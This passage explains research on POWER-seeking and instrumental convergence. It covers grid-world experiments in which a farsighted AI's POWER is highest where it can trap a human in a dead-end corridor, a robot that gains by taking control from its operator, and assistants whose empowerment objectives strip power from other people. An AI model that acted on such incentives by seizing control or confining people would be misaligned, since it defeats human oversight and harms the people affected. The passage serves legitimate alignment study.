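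The follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility*, makes only a weaker claim about this case, that the outcome with the highest common reward is best for every player. For the games in between, it proposes a measure of how well the players' interests fit together. The measure is the highest total reward the players could achieve jointly, minus the total they would have if each could get its own favourite outcome. It equals 0 when one outcome is best for everybody and is negative otherwise. The follow-up leaves open how this measure relates to the scarcity of POWER.

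### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, calculated POWER for two agents of unequal ability on a small grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. For each of many random reward functions, the human first learned the best policy for a world in which the AI had not yet learned anything. The researchers then froze that policy and let the AI learn its own best policy against it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns.

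The AI's POWER at a position is how well it can do from there on average. The human's POWER is how well the frozen policy does on average once the AI is acting on its own goals. The main result is the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all possible positions. A negative correlation means positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

They began with a grid of nine squares and varied how often the two agents had the same goal. When the goals were always identical, the agents' POWER was identical too. The human even did slightly better with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner than the other way round, because the AI made better use of the central position on the human's behalf. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. The correlation rose to zero when the agents had identical goals about a fifth of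 the time.

The AI can still have a reason to take power when the correlation is zero. If the operator in the fork has the same goal as the robot with probability β and an unrelated goal otherwise, the probability that the robot strictly gains from taking control is (1 − β)/3. This is 33 per cent when the goals are unrelated, about 27 per cent at β = 0.2, and zero only when the goals are always the same.

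The larger experiment used a 31-square maze and kept the two agents' goals unrelated. The researchers varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could share a square. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The same physical rule had opposite effects on shortsighted and farsighted agents. Shortsighted agents get in each other's way when they stand next to each other, so both lose POWER. This gives them a shared interest in keeping apart, which makes the correlation less negative. A farsighted AI can use the rule against the human. One corridor in the maze is a dead end, and the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human inside. Harris and Suo saw signs of this option only at discount rates above about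 0.9, where the signs appeared fairly abruptly. In the one-agent fork, patience strengthened the incentive to continue, and here it also gives the AI a way to gain at the human's expense.

According to Harris, in *Summary of the sequence*, the results are direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, because agents whose final goals don't compete still come to compete over which positions are useful. The conflict appears even when the agents can pass through each other, because the rewards depend on where both agents are. A human with a random goal of this kind has preferences about the AI's location, and an AI pursuing its own goal will often frustrate them.

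If each agent cared only about its own square and the two could pass through each other, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. Across all pairs of positions, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's would be exactly zero. Unrelated goals therefore produce conflict only when they concern something the agents share, or when one agent can get in the other's way. People and machines share a world, so it may be realistic to assume that many of their goals concern shared things, but this is an assumption about goals and does not follow from adding a second agent.

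The frozen policy also makes the human look weaker than a real person would be, because the calculation measures how well old habits work in a world that a better optimiser has rearranged. A real person shut in a corridor would change their habits, and might act in advance to avoid being trapped.

### Assistants that aim to give people power

Researchers have also tried making other people's power part of an AI's goal. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work that used empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings, in games between a person and a machine. The machine behaved as an adversary when it minimised the person's empowerment and was helpful when it maximised the person's empowerment.

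*When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) tests assistants in grid worlds with two people. An assistant that learned to maximise its user's empowerment could significantly reduce the other person's influence and rewards. Maximising the empowerment of both people together reduced this harm, but the user then received less reward.

The same trade-off can arise in the fork. Suppose two people with unrelated goals must live with a single choice between A and B, and each person's rewards for the two options are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The person who chooses gets 2/3 on average, and the other gets 1/2. An assistant that takes the choice from the other person and gives it to its user raises the user's average from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the other person's by the same amount. If the two toss a coin for the right to choose, each gets 7/12 on average, which is less than the user gets with full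 control.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI pursue, but not strictly maximise, an aggregate measure of all humans' power. The paper suggests that this objective might be beneficial, and safer than giving an AI a utility function to maximise directly.

In the two-person fork, an assistant with an aggregate goal has a reason not to take the choice for itself. If it picked between A and B ignoring what either person wanted, their average rewards would add up to 1, compared with 7/6 if either person chose. But because the total is the same whichever person chooses, an assistant that maximises a plain sum has no reason to leave the choice with the person who already has it. An assistant whose aggregate gives extra weight to whoever has less power would favour the coin toss.
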